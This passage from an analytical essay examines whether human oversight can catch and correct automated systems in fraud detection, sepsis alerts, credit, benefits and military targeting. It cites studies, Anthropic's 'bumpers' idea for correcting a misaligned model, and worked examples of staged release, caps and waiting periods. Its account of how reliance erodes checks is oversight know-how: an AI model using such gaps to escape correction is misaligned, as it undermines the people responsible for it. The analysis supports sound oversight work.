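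The third premise requires operators to have more than the power to reject an output. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) tested corrections on clinical AI that works through a case in steps. With no intervention, the AI resolved its first error by the next checkpoint in 24% of cases. When it was told only that the output was rejected, it did so in 16% to 32% of cases across three sets, so rejection alone had little or no effect. Structured corrections resolved 67% to 79% of errors, but new potentially harmful problems followed 28% to 33% of them, compared with 16% to 25% of plain rejections. Annotators considered only 72% of the corrections clinically valid. An override protects the individual patient in any case, but to steer the system, an operator needs to say what is wrong and then check the result.

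The fourth premise depends on the use and has little to do with the supervisors. No amount of attention makes a missile strike reversible.

The most serious objection is that reliance on the system weakens several premises at once. As a tool performs well, staff check it less, which weakens the second premise. They order fewer tests for patients it rates as safe, so fewer of its misses are discovered, which weakens the first. They also lose practice in deciding alone, which makes the tool harder to switch off and so weakens the third. A long period of good performance may therefore leave people less able to respond to a decline, while the owner takes it as proof that supervision works.

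A defender can reply that supervision need not depend on what operators notice. The owner can plant errors, audit a random sample that includes unflagged cases, chart the outcomes and schedule days without the tool, and none of these checks weakens as trust grows. Anthropic makes a related case for its own AI models in an essay on "putting up bumpers", which recommends many largely independent safeguards to catch and correct a misaligned model, like the bumpers in a bowling lane.

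The reply answers the objection but changes the conclusion. Independent checks, and an owner who acts on them, correct the system. Having a person approve each recommendation does not guarantee that either is in place. The reply also leaves the fourth premise unchanged. A regulator or buyer who hears that "a human makes the final decision" should therefore ask when someone last planted an error and how long it took to be found.

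### Five uses compared

The table applies the five conditions to five uses. The entries are judgements based on the lags and cases described so far, and a particular owner may do better or worse.

| Use | Errors visible? | Outcomes soon and complete? | Errors small and reversible? | Working fallback? | Owner able and willing to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Missed frauds, yes | Mostly, within weeks | Usually | Older rules | Usually |
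| Sepsis alerts | Extra alerts, yes; missing ones, no | Within two weeks, but treatment distorts them | No | Staff, if in practice | Hospital can stop; vendor must repair |
| Credit scoring | Rarely | No | Partly | Older score or loan officer | For bad loans, yes; for wrong refusals, less so |
| Benefits fraud | To the person accused | Only if people can appeal | Often not | Caseworkers, if the agency kept them | Often not |
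| Military targeting | Rarely before the strike | No | No | Slower human analysis | Able, but under pressure of time |

Card fraud comes closest to correcting itself. Cardholders check their own statements, the bank can refund a payment, and a bank that bears the losses wants to stop them. Correction is less reliable when the system blocks genuine payments, since many customers will just use another card instead of reporting the error, and when criminals exploit a gap quickly.

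For sepsis alerts, whether correction comes early enough depends on the kind of error. Nurses will complain about frequent false alerts, so the hospital is likely to correct them within weeks. A fall in the share of cases caught can last much longer, because each missed patient looks like an ordinary sepsis case that developed quickly. The hospital can expect to correct it only if someone regularly reviews sepsis patients who never set off an alert.

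The long lag is the main problem in credit scoring. Suppose a lender issues 700 loans a month and its default rate rises from 10% to 15%. If the lender waits 12 months for outcomes, it will have issued 420 extra bad loans before it has any evidence. At £5,000 each, they cost £2.1 million. If it watches for missed payments in the first three months instead, it issues 105 extra bad loans, which cost £525,000. Neither method reveals sound applicants whom the lender wrongly refused, and those applicants can't complain about a score they never saw.

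In benefits fraud, the people who know about the errors have little power, and a rise in accusations can look like success. Reviewing only the cases the software flags does not solve this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated payment checks in SNAP, the US food-benefits programme. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 27. When the AI flagged only 60% of those errors, the figures fell to 17 and 25. The combined method depends less on the AI because people can find types of errors the software never flags. These results are simulated and concern wrong payments rather than accusations.

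Military targeting does not meet most of the conditions, and the response to the Minab strike was not self-correction in the sense used here. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). These changes may prevent another such strike, but they came only after a mass killing, letters from more than 160 members of Congress and worldwide press coverage.

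### Ways to buy time

Where the conditions fail, an owner can sometimes arrange for less harm to happen while the evidence arrives.

**Staged release** gives a new version to a few cases first. In the hypothetical hospital, a new version that handles ten cases a day, a tenth of the total, and is wrong 15% of the time makes half an extra error a day. The chart then takes about 67 days to raise an alarm instead of 8.6, but the total is about 43 extra wrong recommendations instead of 138. Staging protects best against severe faults. If the new version is wrong 30% of the time, the total is about 49 instead of 394.

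A limited release is a safeguard only if the owner waits for the evidence. After four weeks at this hospital, outcomes are available for about 140 of the new version's recommendations. A good version would have about 14 errors among them and the worse one about 21, a difference too small to tell them apart with confidence. An owner who expands the release after a month because nothing seems wrong has ruled out only a very high error rate.

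A vendor with many customers can detect a faulty update sooner. If it releases the update to five of its 100 hospitals and pools their outcomes, an alarm comes after about 16 days and the update causes about 525 extra wrong recommendations in total, compared with 9,600 if all the hospitals get it together. Releasing in stages cannot help when conditions change but the software does not, because every site degrades at once.

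**Limits on volume** cap how much a system can do before a person reviews it. Reaching the limit can simply trigger a review. For example, a rule to investigate whenever alerts doubled would have applied to the surge in sepsis alerts at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Cutting off those alerts automatically would have been dangerous, because many of the patients may really have been sicker. A hard cap is safer for fraud accusations, since an agency loses little by investigating a true fraud a month later.

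A cap can also limit the system's output to what people have time to check. Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If an analyst needs 30 minutes to confirm what a site is now, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, and 20 analysts on eight-hour shifts can check only 320 a day. Beyond that number, a commander's approval adds no new information because no analyst has checked the target.

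**Waiting periods** delay the step that nobody can undo. Suppose a benefits agency accuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and gives everyone time to appeal before it takes any money. If half of the wrongly accused appeal successfully and each avoids £2,000 of hardship, the wait saves £20,000. If the delay costs the agency £50 in each of the 80 correct cases, the total cost is £4,000. The wait helps only if people hear about the accusation, and in Michigan many did not.

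The wait protects people most when it is at least as long as the exposure time. If appeals take 60 days to show that a system has degraded, and recognition and repair take another 15, an agency that holds every seizure for 75 days will find and fix the fault before taking anyone's money because of it.

Some decisions cannot wait. A patient with sepsis needs treatment within hours, so the hospital has to rely on a second check at the bedside. A missile launcher may move within minutes, but the building in Minab had been a school for years and had its own website. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, to check the intelligence behind a strike, and that it is unclear whether anyone did this before the Minab strike. It also mentions a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services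 such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Delaying a strike on a fixed site by an hour for such a check would probably have done little harm.
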